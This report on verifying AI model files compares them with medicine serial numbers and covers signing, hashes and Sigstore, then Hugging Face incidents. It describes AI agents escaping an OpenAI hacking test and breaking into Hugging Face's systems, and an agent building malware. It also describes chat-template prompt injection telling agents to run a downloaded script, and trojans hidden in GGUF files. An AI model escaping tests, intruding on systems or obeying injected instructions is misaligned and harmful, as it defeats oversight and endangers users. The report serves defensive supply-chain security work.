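In April 2025 the FDA seized several hundred more counterfeit pens, with lot number PAR0362 and serial numbers beginning 51746517. The lot number was probably genuine. The FDA had six reports of side effects from that lot, and none of them appeared to involve the counterfeits, so real pens from the lot must have been in use. A pharmacist who checked only the lot number would have accepted the fakes.

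The third group, dozens of pens seized in late 2025, had the lot number PAR1229, which the FDA says is also authentic. This time the alert gave no serial numbers. It described how to spot the fakes by their labels, which had "EXP/LOT" to the left of the date and lot number instead of above them. Novo Nordisk had reported these pens on November 18, 2025, nearly three months after the tracing deadline for wholesalers.

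A verification request should expose any pack with an invented serial number, because the manufacturer never issued that number. But if a forger copies one real number onto a thousand packs, each request will confirm the number as genuine. The manufacturer might notice a thousand requests about one number, but only if pharmacies send them. The table gives the likely result for each kind of pack.

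| Check | Real bottle bought back from a patient | Fake with an invented serial number | Fake with a copied serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US verification request | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| EU scan at the pharmacy | Fails, if the first pharmacy cancelled the number | Fails | The first pack scanned passes and later ones fail |
| Claimed sales compared with each seller's records | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless the forger also copied a true history |

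In the European system, if a pharmacist scans a fake pack with a copied number first, the alert comes when another pharmacist scans the genuine pack. The alert still shows that something is wrong, and someone can then examine both packs.

### Serial numbers and hashes

A model's hash does a different job from a medicine pack's serial number. A manufacturer picks the serial number and prints it on the pack. Only a seal connects the number to the tablets, by keeping them in the same bottle, and in the Safe Chain case somebody replaced the seal. A hash is computed from the model's weights, so it needs no seal to connect it to them.

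A hash is more like a lot number than a serial number, except that nobody can put it on a different batch. Every faithful copy of Tern, the invented model, has the same hash. If two medicine packs have the same serial number, at least one of them is false, but two files with the same hash are copies, and neither is more original than the other.

This matters most in a recall. If a manufacturer discovers that a lot is contaminated, the sales records show which wholesalers bought it and which pharmacies they sold it to. In a recall, wholesalers have to give officials their records within one business day, or 48 hours at most, and pharmacies within two business days. If Tern's developer discovers a backdoor in a release, it can publish the hash so that anyone who has the file can recognize it, much as security companies already track malicious model files. But the developer can't tell how many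 copies exist or who has them. The hub may have a record of who downloaded Tern, but not of whom they passed it to. The volunteer's quantized copy has a different hash, so it wouldn't match the warning even though it may have the same backdoor. Somebody would have to trace the derived copies and list their hashes too.

The developer could number its copies, for instance by putting a different customer number in each copy's configuration file. That would help with a model that only a few companies license, because a leaked copy would point to the customer who leaked it. A dishonest customer could delete the number, though. Hiding it in the weights would make it harder to find, but every customer's weights would then have a different hash and need their own signed manifest. The numbers would also count only the copies the developer made. A medicine counterfeiter has to buy bottles or print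 labels for every extra pack, whereas copying a file costs almost nothing.

Checking a hash is easier than checking a serial number. Only the manufacturer has the list of serial numbers it issued, so a pharmacist has to ask and wait. The bank can check Tern on its own in minutes, using a signed manifest and the developer's public key. The drawback is that the developer won't know about a failed check unless someone tells it, even if a hundred companies have copies that fail. Gilead learned of Boulevard's false papers because Safe Chain asked about them.

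Signatures would also have made Safe Chain's histories harder to forge, because a forger would have needed Drogueria Betances's key and not just its name. The licensed wholesaler in Texas, however, would presumably have signed the sales itself, since by Gilead's account it was willing to put its own name to them for a fee.

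## Signing model files with OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

Traditional signing requires publishers to keep a private key secret for years, because anyone who steals it can sign anything in their name. Two projects try to make signing easier for model publishers. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a file format for a signed manifest that covers a whole model release. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in 2025 after work with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Sigstore is a public service that lets developers sign software with an ordinary login, so they don't have to look after a key.

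OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore can be used together or separately. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can also make an OMS signature with its own long-lived key or a company certificate.

### From folder to signature

Suppose the developer of Tern, the invented model, signs version 1.0 with model-signing, the free tool that goes with the format. The tool starts by hashing every file in the folder, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template. An ordinary hash has to run through a file from the first byte to the last, which is slow for a large weight file. The tool can instead cut the file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, hash each one separately and then hash the list of results, as Meiklejohn and colleagues describe:

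H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

H is the hash function, usually SHA-256, and ‖ means joining end to end. The default chunk size is one gigabyte, so a 4.5-gigabyte weight file gives five chunks, which five processor cores can hash at the same time. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so the last step hashes only 160 bytes. If anyone changes one bit in the third chunk, H(C₃) changes, and so does the final value. The final value differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so a recipient has to split the file into chunks of the same size to get a match.

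The tool then writes the manifest. One signature covers the whole manifest, so nobody can pass off a mix of files from different versions as validly signed. If the developer signed every file separately, somebody could combine the weights of one version with the chat template of an older one, and every signature would still be valid.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes wrapping the manifest in three layers. The manifest becomes an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The statement goes into an envelope that also holds the signature. The outermost layer, the bundle, adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

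To sign the statement, the tool creates a new pair of keys and asks the developer to log in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login company returns a token confirming that the developer controls an account, such as release@tern.example. The tool sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and proves that it has the matching private key. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to the account. The tool then signs the statement with the private key, which nobody needs again. An automated job can log in under its own identity, so a company's training system can sign each model without a person logging in.

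The tool then sends the signature, the certificate and the signed hash to Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log. The weights stay with the developer. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The tool puts this proof in the bundle.

The developer uploads the bundle with the model, usually as a file named model.sig. In IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, a signed model on Hugging Face, this file is 11.1 kilobytes of a 17.6-gigabyte release. IBM replaced it around the time it edited the README, about a month after uploading the weights. A signature that covers the whole folder stops matching after any edit, even to the documentation, so the publisher has to sign again.

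After downloading Tern, the bank gives the tool the folder, the bundle, and the identity and login company it expects. The tool checks that the certificate comes from Fulcio and names that identity, that the signature matches the statement, and that the log proof is correct. It then hashes the files again and compares the hashes with the manifest. The certificate will have expired by then, but this doesn't matter if the signing took place during the ten minutes it was valid.

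### How the log works

In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Sigstore applies the same idea to software. Its log gives the victim of a false signature a chance to notice it, but doesn't stop anyone from making one.

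For this to work, the log's operator must not be able to remove or change entries unnoticed. Rekor therefore arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash depends on all the entries below it. In a log with eight entries, whose hashes are h1 to h8, Rekor joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and likewise for h34, h56 and h78. It combines these four hashes in the same way to get h1234 and h5678, then combines those two to get the root hash, which it signs.

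If Tern's signature is entry 6, the proof consists of the three hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The bank doesn't need to see the other entries.

| Step | Taken from the proof | What the bank's tool computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | h6 = H(entry 6) |
| 2 | h5 | h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6) |
| 3 | h78 | h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78) |
| 4 | h1234 | root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678) |

If the result equals the root that Rekor signed, entry 6 is in the log. Nobody knows a practical way to build a false proof, because that would mean finding different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. For a log with a billion entries, the proof has about 30 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte.

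Suppose the operator later deletes entry 3. This changes h34, h1234 and the root. Anyone who kept an earlier signed root can ask for proof that the current log extends the old one, and the operator can't provide it.

Log entries only help if someone checks them, so Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for their own identity. In October 2025 it was still developing a program to do this. The log can also expose a break-in at Fulcio, because false certificates in other people's names would appear in it. But it also lets everyone see who signed what and when. *Speranza* (2023) describes a way to sign software without revealing the signer's identity, but its design can't use the log to detect a compromised certificate authority. A company that wants to keep an upcoming release secret can run its own private copies of Fulcio and Rekor, but then outsiders can't watch the log.

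### What it costs

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the tool on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Size of release (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing and signing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 | 167 | 168 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1,941 |

Signing itself takes about half a second, most of it spent waiting for Rekor. Nearly all the remaining time is spent on hashing, which took just over 32 minutes for the largest model. The 70B release is about nine times the size of the 8B one but took more than 100 times as long, because it didn't fit in the machine's memory and the tool had to read it from disk. The small models' files were already in memory, so their times are lower than they would be if the tool had to read them from disk.

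The time for the largest model may be longer than most users would face. At two bytes per weight, 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes, so the release probably held the weights in more than one format. The manifest has a separate hash for each file, and the Coalition for Secure AI notes that users can choose to check only the files they intend to use.

Hashing a model takes less time than writing it to disk, which developers have to do anyway. For a one-terabyte file, Meiklejohn and colleagues measured 13 minutes to hash and 69 minutes to save.

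Recipients have to hash the files too, perhaps every time a server starts. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured how long this takes for 140 gigabytes of files, about the size of a 70-billion-weight model. The download alone took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor could hash data faster than the disk could store it. Hashing after the download added 53%, because the computer had to read everything back from disk. The test used a fairly slow disk, and a faster one would change the percentages, but hashing during the download should still add less time. These figures don't include checking the signature, which Meiklejohn and colleagues put at about six milliseconds.

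In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) used GPUs, the processors that run most large models, to hash models held in GPU memory. Their fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The top figure is for SHA-3, a less common hash function. For SHA-256 on the same GPU, the gain was at most 30-fold, because ordinary processors have special instructions for it. The baseline was also slow. Hashing their largest model, the 8.6-gigabyte GPT2-XL, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed 14 gigabytes in under a second by working on many chunks at once.

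A better reason to hash on the GPU is that a server usually checks a file before copying it to the GPU, so somebody who controls the server could change the weights in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes checking the weights on the GPU, where they will run. An intruder might still tamper with the checking program unless the hardware can attest to which program ran. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, list this attestation as a future capability that depends on coming Intel technology.

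### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses the OMS format with its own certificate instead of a Sigstore login. Users following its instructions fetch that certificate from NGC's servers, which also supply the models. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace both the certificate and the models, and only users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with the page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature there shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that Meta vouched for it.

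IBM uses Sigstore to sign all the Granite 4.0 models it puts on Hugging Face. It calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break it.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach that Google prototyped on Kaggle, its own hub. People uploaded models as usual, and the hub signed them automatically under the uploader's Kaggle identity. The hub also checked the signature and displayed the result. Users didn't have to learn anything new, but they had to trust Kaggle to sign only what they uploaded.

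Hugging Face also supports an older method, in which publishers sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository, with a key that they manage themselves. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that without a signature, anyone can commit under any name. If the signature matches a key in the publisher's account, the site marks the commit as verified. This label applies to the commit and doesn't mean that anyone has checked a model.sig file. The commit signature stays in the repository's history, so someone who receives only the model files can't check it.

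Two studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used commit signing. The later study is *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Nobody seems to have published a newer count for the whole hub, or a count of OMS signatures. In June 2026, Hugging Face began letting automated jobs upload models without a stored password (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This leaves fewer passwords to steal, but it doesn't sign the models. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists no model-signing feature among the additions of late May and June.

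Software developers sign more often, though mostly without Sigstore. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted 5.87 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Only 0.02% of those signatures were of the type that Sigstore uses. That share of signed commits may overstate how often developers choose to sign. Ruoti (2026) studied 16.1 million commits on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that GitHub had made most of the signatures automatically.

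Optional signing has also worked poorly elsewhere. The Python Package Index, the main site for Python software, dropped support for one kind of signature in 2023 because few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Packages on Maven Central, a site for Java software, are signed because the site requires it. If hubs want most models to be signed, they will probably have to require signatures or sign the models automatically, as Kaggle's prototype did.

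### What a valid signature shows

If the bank's check of Tern passes, somebody who could log in as release@tern.example signed exactly the files in the manifest, and the signing is on public record. A thief with the developer's Hugging Face password could replace the weights, but couldn't produce a matching signature without the signing login too. The check would also help protect the bank if a stranger uploaded an exact copy of Tern under a similar account name and later added a harmful version. The copy would pass because it carries the developer's own signature, but the later version would fail. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log records who signed a file but not where the file came from.

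The check would also pass if an attacker had stolen the signing login, because Fulcio would issue a real certificate and Rekor would record a real entry. If somebody was watching the log, the developer could find that entry and warn people, but the bank might already have been running the false model. A dishonest employee with permission to sign could also sign a false model. Automatic signing on a hub increases this risk, because anyone with the password for uploading a model can then also sign it.

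A signature can also be genuine but come from the wrong person. Anyone can open an email account called tern.releases and use it to sign a backdoored copy of Tern. The tool will reject the copy only if the bank has told it to expect release@tern.example. If the bank copies that address from the download page, an impostor can put their own there instead. IBM avoids this by publishing the expected identity on its own website, in *Signature verification*, while the models are on Hugging Face.

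Even so, users may have trouble finding the right name. IBM's guide gives Granite.Preview@ibm.com, while its model card for *granitelib core r1.0*, a set of Granite add-ons, gives Granite-sign@ibm.com. Each may be correct for its own files, but a user who tries one name after another until the check passes learns only that somebody signed the model. A volunteer's signature on a quantized copy also does not show whether the copy is faithful to the original, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the verifiability gap.

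An attacker who controls the storage can serve an older signed version without forging anything. Suppose Tern 1.0 had a flaw in its chat template that version 1.1 corrected. The attacker can serve the 1.0 files, with their original signature, to everyone who asks for 1.1. Kliukovkin notes that a different model by the same signer would also pass verification. The remedy is to require a particular model name and version in the signed statement, if it includes them, or to fix the exact hash in advance. With either check, the bank still wouldn't learn that version 1.2 came out yesterday, a problem Kliukovkin leaves open. The log could help, but an ordinary check only confirms that one entry exists and doesn't look for later ones.

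The signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that works when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they expect to keep editing the templates and settings. The model-signing tool covers the whole folder except files that belong to git, the version-control system. IBM instructs users to skip two such paths. Skipping files is harmless if nothing in them affects the model, but a user who adds exceptions until an error message goes away could exclude the file that somebody changed.

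Like a hash, a signature can reveal only changes made after it was created. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, but the Coalition for Secure AI recommends also signing as soon as training ends. Training needs separate records because it happens before either signature.

Finally, many people won't check at all. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that hard-to-use tools lead people to skip verification. Kliukovkin says operators who download models to their servers still have to set up the check by hand. He has proposed building it into KServe, a widely used program for running models, to which he contributes. In the proposal's strict mode, the server won't start if the signature is wrong, or if it is missing, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete model.sig. A milder mode logs a warning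 but still starts the model. Kliukovkin includes it only to help companies switch over, and says it doesn't guarantee integrity.

A hub can check signatures for its users and show a badge. This would stop some bad uploads, but anyone who relies on the badge has to trust the hub, and signatures are meant to protect users even if the hub is compromised.

### Whether it is too early, or too expensive

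Meiklejohn and colleagues consider three objections to their proposal: open models have more urgent problems, the tools and the whole field are still changing too fast to settle on a solution, and any workable solution would add too much overhead. They reply that the overhead they measured is acceptable. On timing, they argue that hubs can add signing themselves, so nobody has to build it into the less stable software used to train models.

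The reply about overhead is convincing for computing time. Half an hour for one of the largest open models is little compared with the time it takes to train one, and hashing during the download adds almost no time for recipients. The staff time, which none of the measurements include, is harder to dismiss. Somebody at the bank has to find out which identity to trust and decide what to do when a check fails at a bad moment, and somebody at the developer has to monitor the log.

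The worry about timing has some support, since the October 2025 release of model-signing was still labeled alpha software and the largest hub hasn't adopted the format. But publishers risk little by signing now, because they can sign the same files again if the format changes. A company whose servers depend on the format takes a bigger risk, because a change could stop those servers from starting.

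Whether signing is urgent depends on which attacks are common. Signing helps against attackers who alter another developer's model or pose as that developer, but not against those who upload a malicious model under their own account, because they can validly sign it themselves.

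## Fake and poisoned models on Hugging Face

In most of the attacks that researchers have found on Hugging Face, the attackers opened their own accounts, gave their uploads believable names and waited for downloads, without stealing a developer's password or changing a developer's files. Some victims wanted a modified version of a model that no well-known developer had released, so they had no particular signature to expect.

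### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model gave false information on one subject and performed as before on others. Asked who first landed on the moon, it answered Yuri Gagarin, according to the AI Incident Database. Standard benchmarks did not expose the edit, because one false fact hardly changes a score averaged over many questions.

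They uploaded the model under the account name EleuterAI, without the h. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes this trick as name squatting, which means registering a name that resembles or matches a known organization's in order to exploit its reputation. The page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but according to the AI Incident Database, it didn't mention that the model was rigged.

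Anyone who read the account name carefully could have avoided the fake. Comparing its hashes with those of EleutherAI's original would have shown that the weights differed. A malware scan would have found nothing, because Mithril had changed only some of the weights and had added no code.

### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name, such as tern-ai/tern for the invented model Tern. Many programs refer to a model by this kind of name and download whatever files the name currently leads to. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how a stranger can take over such a name without breaking into anything.

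Suppose a larger company buys Tern's developer, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new address, so the bank's software keeps working and nobody there edits it. But when Saraf and Balassiano published their findings in September 2025, anyone could register a deleted account name. If a stranger registers tern-ai and uploads a model called tern, the redirect stops and the bank's software fetches the stranger's files with no error or interruption.

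If the developer deletes the account without moving the models, the bank's software fails until the stranger uploads their version, which gives the bank some warning.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. In both catalogs they found models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each test, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their computers. Both services ran the code, which gave the researchers access to the environment where the model ran. They removed the code afterwards. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects and in Kaggle's catalog.

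Google had marked the abandoned models as verified, which meant only that they could run on its service. After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared, and it now blocks them.

Checking the account name doesn't help here, because the name is correct. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, where the program requests one particular version of the model. Each version on Hugging Face has an identifier computed from its contents and history, so the stranger can't upload different files under the old identifier. With pinning, the bank's software would stop with an error. An internal copy of the files, like the bank's mirror, also works as long as nobody refreshes it from the old name.

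In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. In 99% of those they analyzed, someone could have silently substituted a different model.

A signature from Tern's developer would usually expose the substitution too. But a company that closes its Hugging Face account may also give up its web domain. Whoever registers the domain next could receive mail for release@tern.example and might then be able to sign as that address. Pinning a version of Tern doesn't depend on who owns the address, but the user then has to decide when to accept corrections.

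### The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

On May 7, 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model. The security company HiddenLayer analyzed it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Its model card was copied from OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's document about the model. The main difference was an instruction to run a program included with the files.

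That program first produced fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then ran a function whose name suggested it verified the files' integrity, but which fetched instructions from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, those instructions led through several steps to software that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without any message.

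Because the instructions were on another site, the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository's files or their hashes. A company that had examined the repository, pinned that version and checked the hashes each time could still have received new malware.

The privacy-filter repository gathered about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and some digits. Some of these accounts also followed a user called anthfu, which led HiddenLayer to six more repositories with a nearly identical program, including one named DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hugging Face removed privacy-filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

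A user who followed a link from OpenAI's website would have reached the right account. Checking the files against a manifest signed by OpenAI would also have exposed the extra program, even if the imitator had copied every genuine file exactly. But the victims were following the attacker's own instructions, which were unlikely to tell them to check a signature. Popularity was a misleading check because the attacker could fake it.

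### Models with no model inside

Some fakes don't contain a model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2* describes one from March 2026 that was presented as Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The repository held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. According to the same analysis (2026), people had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and each of the hub's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished scanning. The file's size alone was a warning sign, since even small language models take up hundreds of megabytes.

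A larger campaign began in September 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The attacker passed them off as small test versions of Qwen2, apparently to attract people who run models on servers with GPUs. The most popular one contained no model. It installed a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency, disguised itself as part of Linux and deleted rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

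The attack relied on a setting in Transformers that allows Python code supplied with a model to run. Some legitimate models need this setting. Once a user turned it on, the malicious code started before any weights would have loaded. Leaving it off would have stopped this campaign. However, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Pluto reported a flaw in February 2026 that let one entry in a configuration file run code even with the setting off, and Hugging Face fixed it in March.

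Pluto uncovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the most popular fake, which was downloaded 28,412 times, though Pluto warns that not every download means an infected server. Antipov says the scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file types but didn't recognize what the Python code would do. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

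AI agents now make such fakes too. On November 24, 2026, a new account published a supposed Llama model that was actually a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog traced it to an AI agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded another model without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

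### Bytes that no program reads

On November 26, 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, all in GGUF format. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 2,428 downloads by the following day. Although the title refers to victims, Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

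Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows trojan inside the model file. A GGUF file has five parts, in this order:

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Header | A mark that identifies the format, and the number of entries in the two tables |
| Metadata table | Settings, the tokenizer and the chat template |
| Tensor table | The name, shape and position of each tensor, which is a block of weights |
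| Padding | Filler, so that the weights start at a suitable position |
| Weights | The numbers themselves |

A program that runs the model uses the tensor table to find each block of weights, and it reads nothing else in that part of the file. The table therefore also shows where the model ends:

end of model = start of weights + the largest value of (tensor's offset + tensor's length)

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trojan of about 11.47 megabytes hidden after the end of the model data. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio ignore the extra bytes, so the model works normally and the user gets no warning. Comparing the file's length with the end of the last tensor reveals them. For example, if the weights start at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes after that, the model ends at byte 5,006,000,000.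 A file of 5,017,470,000 bytes would then have 11.47 megabytes left over, far more than padding would explain.

The attacker also tried to hide the trojan from scanners. In one file, the attacker added half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the attacker compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

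Safetensors files don't allow this trick. The standard loader refuses a file if the tensors it lists don't fill it exactly.

### Templates as triggers

A trojan does nothing until a program reads it, so Mir2k used the chat template to get it started. The altered template added a message, invisible in the chat window, that told the model to begin every answer with a line of commands. These commands extracted the trojan from the model file on the user's disk, but only if the user copied and ran them, so loading the model was not enough to infect a computer.

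Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on November 22 and 24 and added the trigger to the templates on November 26, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick. People who downloaded the models before then have the trojan without the trigger. Anyone who tested the first version and then updated automatically would have received the trigger too.

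The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained no trojan. When the user's latest message included the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to carry it out. Malspark couldn't obtain the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

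Fogel and colleagues had already tested this kind of attack in the laboratory, on 18 models and four programs for running them. Their experiments included trigger phrases and the hijacking of an agent's tools, the pattern timdedid followed. Düzgün notes that many programs that run GGUF models process templates in a restricted environment, where a template can't run commands on the computer. That restriction doesn't stop these attacks, because the template only has to add text that the model or the user then acts on. Safetensors releases have the same weakness, though their template is in a separate file.

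### Why ordinary checks missed them

A signature or a hash comparison with an original would not have helped these users much. All five models were advertised as versions without the usual safety restrictions, and people who want such versions often have to get them from strangers. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hub hosted more than 6,500 models labelled this way in July.

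The account had some warning signs. It was new, and it had created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released, such as Qwen4-27B. But many honest volunteers also have new accounts.

KIberblick reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's malware scan covers only files under two gigabytes. A quantized model with nine billion weights, like the more popular of Mir2k's two, is usually larger. Malspark has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks files for extra bytes and suspicious templates. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights but a different hash. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises users to read its code before running it.

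By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available on Ollama, another hub, where the page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick recognized the file without downloading it, because the model file's SHA-256 hash in Ollama's manifest matched one that Malspark had published. A recall by hash works the same way, and it also finds exact copies under different names.

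Five models out of 3.27 million is less reassuring than it may seem, because only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, by Faisal's account, which makes the rate among those about one in 45,000. The scan also missed anything Hugging Face had already deleted, including most of the fake Qwen2 models. And gguf-radar examines templates and hidden bytes, so it can't find a trigger trained into the weights. The downloads were unevenly spread, with one of Mir2k's models accounting for 1,488 of them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

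### The break-in at the hub

In all these cases, Hugging Face delivered files that account holders had uploaded. An intruder who controlled the hub's storage could do more harm by changing a model published under its real developer's name. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had escaped from a test of their hacking ability at OpenAI, and OpenAI believes they were looking for solutions to the test. They had access for about two and a half days before Hugging Face cut it off on July 13.

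The agents probably didn't change any hosted weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. The company published a detailed timeline on July 27, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists public models as unaffected.

It is less clear whether the agents could have changed weights, but their access was broad enough that an outsider can't rule it out. A single stolen credential gave them administrator access to several internal clusters (groups of servers), and they also gained permission to change source code. Neither Hugging Face's first statement nor noze's timeline settles whether this access extended to the stored weights. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the agents read a store of 136 keys, although Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other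 attempts to reach credentials and keys.

Hugging Face had stronger evidence about its own software than about the models it hosts. It found no unauthorized changes to the source code, and its published packages matched their expected hashes. To check models in the same way, it would need a list of hashes that the intruders could not have edited. About the models, the company said only that it found no evidence of tampering, and outsiders mostly have to rely on its investigation. Outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face, but noze still considered independent confirmation an open question. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, also examined the incident, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but their assessment concerned the models' behavior.

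If Tern's developer or the bank had recorded the model's hashes before the break-in, they could download Tern again and check the files themselves against those hashes. A signature would let a new user check the files without an earlier copy, if the user knew whose signature to expect. Pinning a version would be less reliable, because the hub decides which files to send for that version.

Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, since a thief could use a stolen token to overwrite a developer's files.

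### Which checks would have worked

Pinned versions and recorded hashes mainly protect people who already have a good copy. Most of the fakes targeted newcomers, who have to decide whether to trust an account they have never used. The table assumes that the real developer signs its releases and that users get the developer's account name, hashes and signing identity from outside the hub. Nobody is known to have made the change described in the last row.

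| Incident | Hash | Publisher signature | Pinned version | File scan | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | Yes | Yes | Not for new users | No | Yes |
| Reused account name | Yes | Usually, unless the signing address has also changed hands | Yes | Depends on what the attacker adds | No, the name is correct |
| Imitation Privacy Filter | Yes, if the list covers every file | Yes | No, the malware came from another site | Did not keep it off the trending list | Yes |
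| Fake Qwen2 models | Often no original to compare | Yes | Not for new users | No | Yes |
| Malicious GGUF models | Only to recognize copies of a known bad file | No, the uploader can sign them | Keeps out Mir2k's later trigger, but not the trojan | Only a scan designed for GGUF | Gives a warning at most |
| Weights altered by an intruder at the hub | Yes, if recorded elsewhere | Yes | Not reliably | Unlikely | No |

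## Checking a compressed copy against the signed original

The volunteer's GGUF copy of Tern, the invented model, can't match the developer's signed manifest, because quantization rewrites almost all the weights. The strongest check is re-derivation, in which somebody repeats the quantization from the same inputs and checks whether the output is bit-for-bit identical. For most popular GGUF files, nobody outside the publisher has all the information needed to do this.

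### Rounding weights in blocks

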